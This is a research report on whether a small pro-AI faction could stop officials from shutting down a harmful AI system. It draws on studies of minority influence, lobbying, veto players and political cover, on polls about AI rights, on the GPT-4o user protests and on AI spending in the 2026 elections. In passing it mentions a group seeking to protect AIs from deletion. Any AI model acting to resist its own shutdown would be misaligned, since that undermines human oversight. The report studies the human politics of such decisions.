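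A minority that succeeds may not get the credit. Psychologists call a majority's tendency to adopt an idea and forget who fought for it "social cryptomnesia". Vernet and colleagues (2009) asked women about women's rights and about feminist activists, and all of them viewed the rights much more favourably than the activists. The public might similarly accept some protection for AI systems while continuing to dislike the pro-AI faction.

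Juries are a closer comparison to a shutdown decision, because jurors discuss something that matters and have to reach a verdict. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times out of ten. Minorities sometimes win people over in public, and Prislin notes that open changes of opinion are more common in groups that must agree on a decision than in experiments where people consider a message alone.

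The position a faction defends may matter as well as its size. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux asked six-person mock juries, split four to two, to deliberate on a civil lawsuit. Verdicts and jurors' attitudes moved towards finding the defendant not liable, possibly because a plaintiff has to prove the case. Defenders of an AI system might have a similar advantage if the law required officials to prove that the system was dangerous before shutting it down.

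Officials would have days or weeks to decide on an urgent shutdown, while private doubts may take years to become a new public norm. The faction could expect a hearing and might make some officials uneasy, but it probably wouldn't persuade enough of them in time to change the decision. If the decision had to be unanimous, one determined official could block it without persuading anyone, as a lone juror can prevent a verdict.

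## How do small organised groups win without persuading the public?

Small organised groups usually win by influencing the few people who make a decision while most of the public is divided, indifferent or unaware. They are most likely to win when they only need to stop something. Research on American lobbying suggests that these advantages are smaller than the famous cases imply, and that they shrink when opponents organise.

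### Why a few people with a lot at stake out-organise the many

A small group that stands to gain a lot often fights harder than a large group whose members would each lose a little. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, traced this to the free-rider problem. If a campaign lowers the price of sugar, shoppers who didn't support it pay the lower price too, so each has little reason to contribute.

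Suppose that a campaign costs C and that its success is worth V to the whole group. A member who would receive a fraction F of the benefit gains by paying for the entire campaign alone if FV is greater than C, or

F > C / V.

If a campaign costs $1 million and success is worth $3 billion, a company can profit from funding it alone as long as its share of the benefit, F, exceeds 1 in 3,000. A company with a 1 percent share would gain $30 million, so it could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. If 340 million shoppers split the $3 billion equally, each would get about $9, so none of them would hire a lobbyist.

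The US sugar programme, which keeps domestic prices high, fits this pattern. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the programme brings farmers an extra $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year and costs consumers an estimated $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. That is roughly $7 to $10 per American. ACSH's *The Sticky and Sickly(?) Price of America’s Sugar Subsidy* reports that the largest 1 percent of farms planted a quarter of all sugar acreage in 2022. If the benefits follow acreage, those farms gain $350 million to $675 million a year.

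Large groups can sometimes overcome this problem. Econlib describes Olson's "by-product theory", in which an organisation sells its members something they want for themselves, such as insurance, and spends the profits on lobbying. People also contribute more than self-interest predicts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called Olson's argument the "zero contribution thesis" and pointed to experiments in which people could keep money or put it into a common pool. They typically contributed about half in a single round, although contributions fell when the game continued. Conviction can therefore hold a group together for a while even when its members don't have much money at stake.

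Olson's theory explains who turns up to lobby. Whether they win depends on how officials reach the decision.

### Holding the balance between larger sides

A pivotal group's leverage depends on how evenly the larger sides are balanced. In a 100-member parliament where three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 seats, any two can reach the 51 votes needed for a majority, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as either of the others. If the largest party gains two seats from the second, it can govern alone, and the smallest party has no leverage.

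Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) has been in both situations. In the 2017 British election it won 0.9 percent of the vote and 10 of the 650 seats. The Conservatives fell just short of a majority and promised an extra £1 billion for Northern Ireland in return for the DUP's support. In December 2019 the Conservatives won a majority of 80. A few weeks later Parliament approved a Brexit agreement that the DUP strongly opposed.

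The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned to ban alcohol in the United States, used the same kind of leverage in elections. It backed any candidate who would vote for its bills, whatever his party and even if he drank. Its supporters were valuable because each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. In 1905 the League opposed Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had won two years earlier by more than 100,000 votes. He lost by about 43,000, although the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor won on the same day. About 21,500 voters, or 2.4 percent of those who voted for either main candidate, could have produced that margin by switching. The League took the credit, but his party's links to an unpopular political boss in Cincinnati also hurt Herrick.

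The American embargo on Cuba shows how a pivotal voting bloc can preserve a policy. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes how farm groups pressed for years to sell food to Cuba and made little progress against opposition from many Cuban Americans. Cuban Americans were only about 0.4 percent of the US population in 2000, but neither party wanted to risk losing their votes because most of them lived in Florida, which decided that year's presidential election by 537 votes.

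A small faction has this leverage only if the larger sides are willing to bargain with it. Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, came second in the 2025 federal election with about 21 percent of the vote. The other parties refused to govern with it, and the conservatives formed a coalition with the Social Democrats instead. A faction that both main parties consider unacceptable can have less influence than the DUP even if it is much larger.

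### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Each additional veto player can make a policy harder to change. The political scientist George Tsebelis explained why in *Veto Players* (2002). For example, the possible policies might lie on a line from 0 (no regulation) to 100 (a complete ban), with the existing policy at 50. Each veto player has a preferred point on the line and accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to that point.

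If current policy is at 50, a veto player whose ideal is 60 will accept anything between 50 and 70, and one whose ideal is 80 will accept anything above 50. Together they can agree on any new policy between 50 and 70. Adding a third player with an ideal of 45 makes change impossible, because that player accepts only policies between 40 and 50. A third player with an ideal of 70 would make no difference, since they would accept everything the other two could agree on. An additional veto therefore matters only if its holder would reject something the others would accept.

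The US Senate shows how few people a blocking minority can represent. Under the filibuster rule, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can block them. Each state has two senators regardless of its size. In the 2020 census, the 20 smallest states had 33.9 million of the country's 331.4 million residents. Their 40 senators and one from Utah, the next smallest state, would represent about 11 percent of the population. A senator needs only about half of a state's votes, so 5 or 6 percent of the population could in principle elect all 41.

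If the president vetoes a bill, 34 senators are enough to uphold the veto. The 17 smallest states, with 7.4 percent of the population, could supply them.

These are theoretical minimums. The smallest states include Vermont and Wyoming, whose senators rarely agree on anything controversial, so real blocking minorities represent many more people. In April 2013, for example, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers failed despite winning 54 votes to 46. About nine in ten Americans supported such checks in polls at the time.

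Polls of this kind can exaggerate how isolated a blocking group is. In 2016, Maine voters rejected background checks with about 52 percent against, and Nevada voters approved them with just over 50 percent in favour. Evidently, many people who agree with a proposal in a survey do not feel strongly enough to vote for it after hearing the other side's campaign.

Whether a group can get what it wants by blocking a decision depends on what happens if nobody acts, and the existing policy does not always continue. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 but wrote the law to expire after ten years. In 2004 the ban's supporters therefore needed a majority to renew it, and the gun lobby only had to prevent the renewal.

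### Decisions that the public does not watch

Organised groups have more influence over subjects that voters ignore. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over control of companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters care about the rules for hostile takeovers, and few politicians understand them, so ministers relied on business for expertise and often let it help write the rules. Dutch managers kept strong defences against takeovers despite government proposals to weaken them.

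The politics of executive pay were different because the issue angered voters, which gave politicians in France and the United States a reason to act against managers. Technical expertise also helped business less in an argument about fairness. Culpepper concluded that managers usually get their way when voters aren't paying attention to an issue, and that their advantage shrinks when voters start to.

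Most lobbying takes place on a few prominent issues, while many others attract very little. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, examined a random sample of 137 issues on which groups had reported lobbying the US government. Eight issues involved more than 300 groups each, while the median issue involved 15. The half of the issues with the least lobbying accounted for under 3 percent of the total.

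A group's chance of success also depends on whether other organised groups pay attention. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) found that business did worse than citizen groups when it faced opposition. When nobody opposed it or took an interest, business was much more likely to succeed than other groups that also had no opponents. But such cases were relatively rare, because business campaigns usually drew a challenge.

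### How often lobbying changes policy

The most thorough test of lobbying's influence is in a 2009 book by Baumgartner, Berry and others. To avoid studying only famous cases, they asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists, weighted towards the most active organisations, to name the last issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

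Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where it had changed by then, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time. Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

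The researchers also estimated how a side's chances changed, holding other factors constant. The first row of the table compares a side that has fewer resources than its opponents (at the 20th percentile) with one that has more (at the 80th percentile).

| | Chance that defenders keep the policy for two years | Chance that challengers get some change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer resources → more resources | 76 → 94 percent | 17 → 32 percent |
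| President's administration not opposed → opposed | 88 → 29 percent | 24 → 6 percent |

A resource advantage helped, but its effect weakened over four years. The administration's position mattered much more. A small group with one ally in the White House may therefore be better placed than a rich coalition without one, although presidents may also prefer to join fights they expect to win.

Money seems to matter so little partly because rich groups often face other rich groups, and partly because they join forces with poorer ones. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources between the sides. Defenders with a large advantage kept the existing policy in six of seven cases, while challengers with a large advantage got a change in only five of twelve, almost exactly the rate for all 98 issues. There are very few cases, but they suggest that money is more useful for blocking policy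 changes than for enacting them.

These results probably understate the influence of wealthy interests. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policies already reflect earlier lobbying, so a group that won a tax break in 1985 appears in the data as defending the status quo. Some proposals never reach the agenda. The sample also under-represents court cases and minor regulations, where quiet influence may be strongest, and it predates the 2010 court rulings that allowed unlimited independent spending on American elections.

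### Does policy follow the affluent or the public?

Gilens and Page's better-known *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) was much more pessimistic about the public's influence. It compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed policies with what the US government did in the next four years, and concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or none.

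The "elites" in the data were people at the 90th income percentile, whose opinions were very similar to those of middle-income people. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the outcomes in *When do the Rich Win?*. According to the Institute for Free Speech's summary, the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of policies, and the affluent won 53 percent of the disagreements. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Gilens and Page replied that winning is different from having influence, because people who agree with the rich will get what they want even if officials listen only to the rich.

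In the largest recent reassessment, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), Enns argues that Gilens's earlier work, on which the 2014 article built, created an illusion by looking only at policies on which income groups disagreed by more than 10 percentage points.

An invented example of Simpson's paradox shows how this can happen. Suppose some policies are more popular with the rich than with the poor. They pass 30 percent of the time when 20 percent of the poor support them, and 40 percent of the time when half do. Other policies are more popular with the poor. They pass 20 percent of the time when half of the poor support them, and 30 percent of the time when 80 percent do. Within each set, more support from the poor makes a policy more likely to pass. But if a researcher combines equal numbers of all four kinds, the average chance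 of passing is 30 percent at every level of support, and the poor seem to have no influence.

Enns then created 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, with a true value of 0.164 for each. Gilens's method produced an estimate of 0.49 for the rich and −0.01 for the poor, close to the published results. When Enns corrected the problem in the real data, the two estimates were nearly equal. This does not prove that the groups have equal influence, because their opinions are too similar to separate their influence using these data. In further simulations, the estimates for the two groups were similar even when only one group had any influence.

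The data are more informative about the public as a whole. In Enns's analysis, public support and business group support both predicted which policies passed. The estimate for the public was somewhat larger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, questioned how much this changes the political picture. Policies still passed more often when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent, because it also applies to policies that most of them oppose. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It is hard to see how a higher chance of that cut would have benefited the affluent, since 83 percent of them did not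 support it.

This evidence doesn't settle how much influence billionaires have, because surveys of the general public include too few of them. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, as much as two teachers might earn together. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that officials ignore the public, so a small group that opposes a clear majority is at a real disadvantage.

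### How political cover works

A group gives an official political cover when its support, or a reason it supplies, makes one of the official's options easier to defend. Unlike a veto player, the group has no power over the decision.

Officials want political cover because they fear blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to equally large gains. A politician who closes a hospital to save every taxpayer a few dollars will hear from the patients but not the taxpayers. Politicians therefore try to hand such decisions to someone else, share responsibility with their opponents, or find an expert who says there was no alternative.

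A group's reputation can help its allies more than its size or money. American telephone companies paid for the whole campaign to get Congress to abolish a 3 percent tax on calls. They recruited consumer groups and organisations of Mexican Americans, who made many long-distance calls, to sign letters and appear at press conferences. A member of the coalition told Baumgartner and colleagues that the campaign needed "a human face". The recruits also wanted the tax gone, and their support let legislators say they were voting for consumers.

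Experiments show that explanations affect how voters judge politicians. Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and Robert Van Houweling (2015) wrote to US senators as constituents with different views on immigration, and found that most senators adapted their explanations to the reader. In a separate survey, these tailored explanations increased support for the senators, especially among people who disagreed with their votes.

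David Broockman and Daniel Butler (2017) persuaded American state legislators to send constituents letters stating their positions on issues, some with detailed arguments and some with almost none. Voters often adopted the legislator's position. Those who had held the opposite view did not rate the legislator any lower, even when the letter gave little justification. This suggests that politicians may need less public support than they think before taking a position on subjects where voters have weak opinions.

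Politicians can also wrongly believe that they have public support. Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, what their constituents thought about issues such as gun control and abortion. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative positions. Republicans were furthest off, by more than 20 percentage points on some questions.

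Broockman and Skovron suggest that these errors arise partly from who contacts politicians. Conservative citizens were more likely to get in touch, particularly with Republican politicians, so the people a politician heard from were more conservative than the district. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not control who contacted whom, and politicians may also assume that voters share their own views. If the explanation is right, politicians could mistake a few hundred persistent callers for a much larger part of the public.

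### Does cover change decisions or excuse them?

Most examples of political cover are ambiguous because officials who have already made up their minds also look for reasons to give in public. A minister who quotes a sympathetic professor may have changed course because of the professor, or may have decided first and then looked for a professor who agreed. To show that cover mattered, we need to know what the official would have done without it.

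The closing of American military bases is one of the clearest cases in which political cover seems to have changed the outcome. Members of Congress protected the bases in their districts, and from 1977 to 1988 the government closed no major base. Congress then created an independent commission to draw up a single list of closures, which would take effect unless Congress rejected all of it. Members could vote against the list, blame the commission and let the closures go ahead. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations. But the new procedure also reversed the default, so members who wanted to save a base had to win a vote instead of preventing one.

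Field experiments show that contact from a few citizens can change legislators' votes. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In New Mexico, Butler and David Nickerson (2011) gave some legislators the results of a survey of their own districts before a vote on tax rebates. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

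It is unclear whether the calls in Michigan worked by giving legislators political cover or by making them think more voters cared. The New Mexico result suggests that legislators' beliefs about voters matter. That would limit a small faction's influence, because an accurate poll could undo the impression its callers made. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2020) offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' opinions, only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

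Cover can also fail. The telephone companies did not get their tax abolished during the study, even though they had consumer allies and faced no explicit opposition. Overall, the evidence suggests that cover can tip an undecided official on a minor issue, but there is little evidence that it leads officials to defy a majority that is paying attention.

### Why famous victories mislead

People study the Anti-Saloon League because it won. If 1,000 small groups each had a 2 percent chance of changing a national policy, about 20 would succeed. A historian who examined those 20 would probably find committed members and clever tactics in all of them, but many of the 980 losers would have had them too. The random sample of 98 issues is therefore more informative than a collection of success stories.

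Publicity seems to weaken a small group's ability to block change, although the evidence is mixed. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, the existing policy survived four years on 43 of the 64 issues with low or moderate publicity, but on only 15 of the 34 with high or very high publicity. The relationship across their four levels of publicity was not statistically significant, and the researchers note that the press may cover an issue because change is already likely. They also cite Mark Smith's finding that the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's most powerful business groups, largely failed to get what it wanted. The issues that united its members also tended to unite consumers, environmentalists and unions against them.

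A small group's win can be reversed once its opponents organise, as the League's was. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned alcohol, took effect in 1920. Brewers, unions and some very rich taxpayers campaigned against it, and the Depression made the lost jobs and tax revenue harder to accept. In the state votes on repeal in 1933, about 73 percent of voters chose to end Prohibition.

Even at its peak, the League depended on broad support. It worked through Protestant churches with millions of members, and about half of the states had banned alcohol before the national amendment passed. The amendment also needed the votes of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, which no small bloc could have supplied by itself. Gun-rights groups also represent many gun owners who never join them.

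Other small groups succeeded because their opponents had little reason to fight. Few shoppers would change their vote over $10 worth of sugar, and most Americans never had to think about trade with Cuba.

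## How large is the pro-AI faction, and what has it won so far?

Nobody has measured how many people would side with an AI system that was harming others. Polls on milder views suggest that a few percent of Americans are strongly attached to a chatbot, and that few people, even among those who confide in AI systems, want them to have human-like rights. When OpenAI withdrew a popular model, GPT-4o, users protested and won another six months of access. Companies and investors who oppose limits on AI have far more money than these users, but by the November 2026 elections they had not persuaded Congress to override state AI laws.

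### Who might belong to the faction

Some potential members are attached to a particular chatbot. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) screened 4,031 American adults who use the internet and classed 27 percent as companion users, who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Of these users, 24 percent (roughly 6 percent of all adults online) would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and 16 percent (roughly 4 percent of all adults online) strongly agreed that they would feel a personal loss without it. These numbers depend on a broad definition of companion use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten Americans used chatbots for emotional support and fewer for companionship.

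These users don't belong mainly to one party. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 19 percent of Republican companion users and 15 percent of Democratic ones strongly agreed that they would feel a loss. So neither party has an obvious reason to take up their cause.

Other people think that AI systems matter morally for their own sake, or soon will. Few organisations campaign on this. In August 2025 the Guardian described one, the United Foundation of AI Rights, which wanted to protect AI systems from deletion, among other things. Its founder said that three humans and seven AIs led it. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, is more cautious. He wants legislators to keep the question of AI consciousness open, but writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness.

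A few people would welcome AI replacing humans. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. No good poll seems to have measured how many people agree with him.

Companies and investors who oppose limits on AI are the best organised part of the pro-AI faction. They want fewer rules for a product they sell or fund, and most of them would lose as much as anyone else if an AI system turned against people.

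Supporting AI development or caring about AI welfare is different from siding with an AI against humanity. An investor may oppose regulation because she expects AI to cure diseases. Someone who worries that AI systems could suffer may want companies to stop building them. Both could support shutting down a system that was hurting people, so counting these groups as part of the faction would greatly exaggerate its size.

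### What people tell pollsters

The Sentience Institute, a research group, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. Sentience is the ability to have experiences, such as pain. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results up to 2023, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) adds those from late 2024. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) covers only people who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support.

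| View | Who answered | Share who held it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient robots or AIs already exist | 1,099 US adults, late 2024 | 17 percent (45 percent said no, 38 percent were not sure) | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | US adults, 2023 | 38 percent | Anthis and colleagues |
| Some very advanced AIs should have limited rights | 353 US adults who had used AI for emotional support, September 2025 | 38 percent | Verasight |
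| Advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans | The same 353 people | 8 percent (34 percent wanted no rights for any AI) | Verasight |
| Governments should ban the development of sentient AI | 1,099 US adults, late 2024 | 66 percent of those with an opinion | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Governments should ban AI that is smarter than humans | US adults, 2023 | 63 percent | Anthis and colleagues |

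The 38 percent who supported legal rights in 2023 were asked about sentient AI, which most people do not believe exists. Legal rights could also mean anything from protection against cruelty to a right not to be switched off. Support was 8 percent in a sample that was asked about rights similar to those of humans, although everyone in that sample had turned to AI for emotional help.

Loosely worded survey questions can make sympathy for AI look much more common than it is. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68 percent of 1,000 Americans agreed that non-human entities "(e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" have feelings. Someone who believes that only animals have feelings could agree with that statement.

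Support for AI rights could still grow. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked 67 experts to forecast public opinion after the creation of the first digital mind, a computer system with experiences of its own. About 50 answered these questions, and the median expert expected half of citizens to favour basic protection from harm and 30 percent to favour civil rights beyond that. The experts disagreed widely, and nobody has a track record of forecasting this kind of opinion.

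Limits on AI are much more popular than fast development with few rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until developers had proved it safe or never built, and that only 5 percent supported the current path of fast, unregulated development.

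Public opinion was no friendlier to AI in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey, found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and that more adults expected it to harm society than to benefit it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US citizens and found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. In a November NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

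It is less clear how many of these critics would hold out under pressure, which matters more in models of committed minorities than how many dislike AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported shortly before the elections that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. But in exit polling cited in *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation), 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. People often rate an issue as important when a pollster names it, so the exit polling may overstate how many vote on it.

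### Why a few percent may be careless answers

Some people who take a survey click through it without reading, misunderstand a question or give a silly answer on purpose. This barely changes the result for a common opinion, but it can account for most of the apparent support for a rare one. If a share c of respondents answer carelessly, a careless person picks a given answer with probability r, and a share t of the careful ones truly hold the view, then the poll will show

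observed share = (1 − c)t + cr.

Suppose 6 percent of respondents answer at random and the question has three options, so r is one third. If 1 percent of careful respondents hold the view, the poll will show 2.9 percent, and about two thirds of the apparent supporters will have picked that answer at random. If 66 percent hold it, the poll will show 64 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

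In the 2024 AIMS survey, 15 percent of respondents said that they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, although only 29 percent had ever had a conversation with a robot or an AI. The true share who have read such a book is surely much lower. Some respondents may have been thinking of an article, and others may have wanted to seem well informed. Surveys can produce even less believable answers. In a 2022 Pew experiment with volunteers from online panels, 12 percent of the adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

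The results also depend on who is surveyed. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for studies, and 11 percent of them thought that sentient AIs exist, compared with 17 percent in the main sample. Small samples add uncertainty. Among people who use AI for emotional support, the share who want human-like rights for AI could be anywhere from about 4 to 12 percent, given Verasight's margin of error.

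A poll that found 3 percent of the public siding with AI against humanity would therefore be weak evidence that more than a few such people exist. Actions that require some sacrifice are better evidence, and the campaign to save GPT-4o is the best-documented example.

### How GPT-4o's users won, then lost

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting complaints and petitions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from the following week. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, often in the language of grief, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss "a huge blow". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who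 had cried all morning.

Many users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Lai argues that this turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights, although the analysis can only show that complaints about lost choice and talk of rights tended to appear together.

The 1,482 posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, about four posts each, so the protest looked larger than the number of people behind it. A few hundred persistent users can evidently fill a feed, though more people certainly protested in other languages, on other sites or without the hashtag.

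OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their feedback to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

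On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a new revolt by users, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The campaign continued after the model was retired. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts from the movement, of which 11 percent concerned collective action and 10 percent concerned user rights and the governance of AI.

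The 0.1 percent figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1 percent could be several hundred thousand people. The model was also available mainly to paying subscribers, who had to select it themselves. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option.

The protesters succeeded in August because OpenAI wanted to keep them as customers and could easily grant their request. It still had the model and could restore access without taking GPT-5 away from anyone, so most other users had no reason to object. By February, OpenAI had a warmer replacement and had given two weeks' notice, and most people who used GPT-4o in August had stopped using it. The protesters could cancel their subscriptions, but they had no vote or veto within OpenAI.

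The fight to keep GPT-4o was much easier than one over a dangerous system would be. OpenAI was simplifying its product list, and no government or frightened public was demanding the model's removal. The shutdown was also only partial, since OpenAI kept the model available to software developers when it left ChatGPT. Even so, the users won a delay and some changes to later models, but then lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

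### The fight over state AI laws

AI companies suffered their largest defeat in Congress on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the ban. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, Ted Cruz, voted to drop it. Still, the industry failed on the easiest route through the Senate, since a budget bill needs only a simple majority.

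Later that year, supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but failed again. In December 2025, President Trump gave them part of what they wanted through an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can discourage states from passing new ones. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations. One ally in the White House has helped the industry more than its supporters in Congress have, which fits the lobbying research described earlier.

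### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table draws on NDTV Profit and on Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
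|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules on AI | Stricter rules on AI |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | The AI company Anthropic, which gave about half of the first $80 million |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

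Both networks rely largely on money from the technology industry and promote AI, but they disagree about how the government should regulate it.

Leading the Future's record looks better than Public First's, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network and an allied committee failed to save a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so we can't infer much about AI from that loss.

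Both networks focused on primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept that found $50.7 million of spending in primaries, while only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept's reporter concluded that the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt about AI and data centres.

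Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so factors other than money may have mattered more.

The winning campaign also reduced support for the network. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from the network in October.

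Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere who won after campaigning against data centres or the industry. Politicians who watched those races have a reason to avoid AI money.

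The industry is still strongest at blocking legislation. After the elections, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the industry would normally need 60 votes too to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws. If Congress does nothing, companies avoid strict federal rules but remain subject to any laws the states pass.

### The organised opposition

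People who want limits on AI can also act as a committed minority, and some of them work for the companies that build it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter supporting control of the speed of AI development. They are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of people who may still have been using GPT-4o, but companies would find them much harder to replace than subscribers, and some would help carry out any shutdown. Brockman's cancelled donation suggests that executives take their employees' objections seriously. The letter's effect is harder to judge, because the companies that paused work later in 2026 were also responding to security incidents.

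State legislators have begun to rule out legal personhood for AI, the status that lets a human or a company own property and go to court in its own name. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill 94 to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

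Ohio's bill goes further. The version described in the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry, own property or hold a leadership position in a company.

The lopsided vote in Oklahoma shows that AI personhood has little support among politicians, but not that they consider the subject urgent. The bill had not become law when LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) recorded its latest action in April, and Ohio's was still in committee that month. Several of the bills are not mainly about AI. A Washington legislator proposed his after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river, and the bill would deny legal status to AI along with the weather and astronomical objects. Other sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

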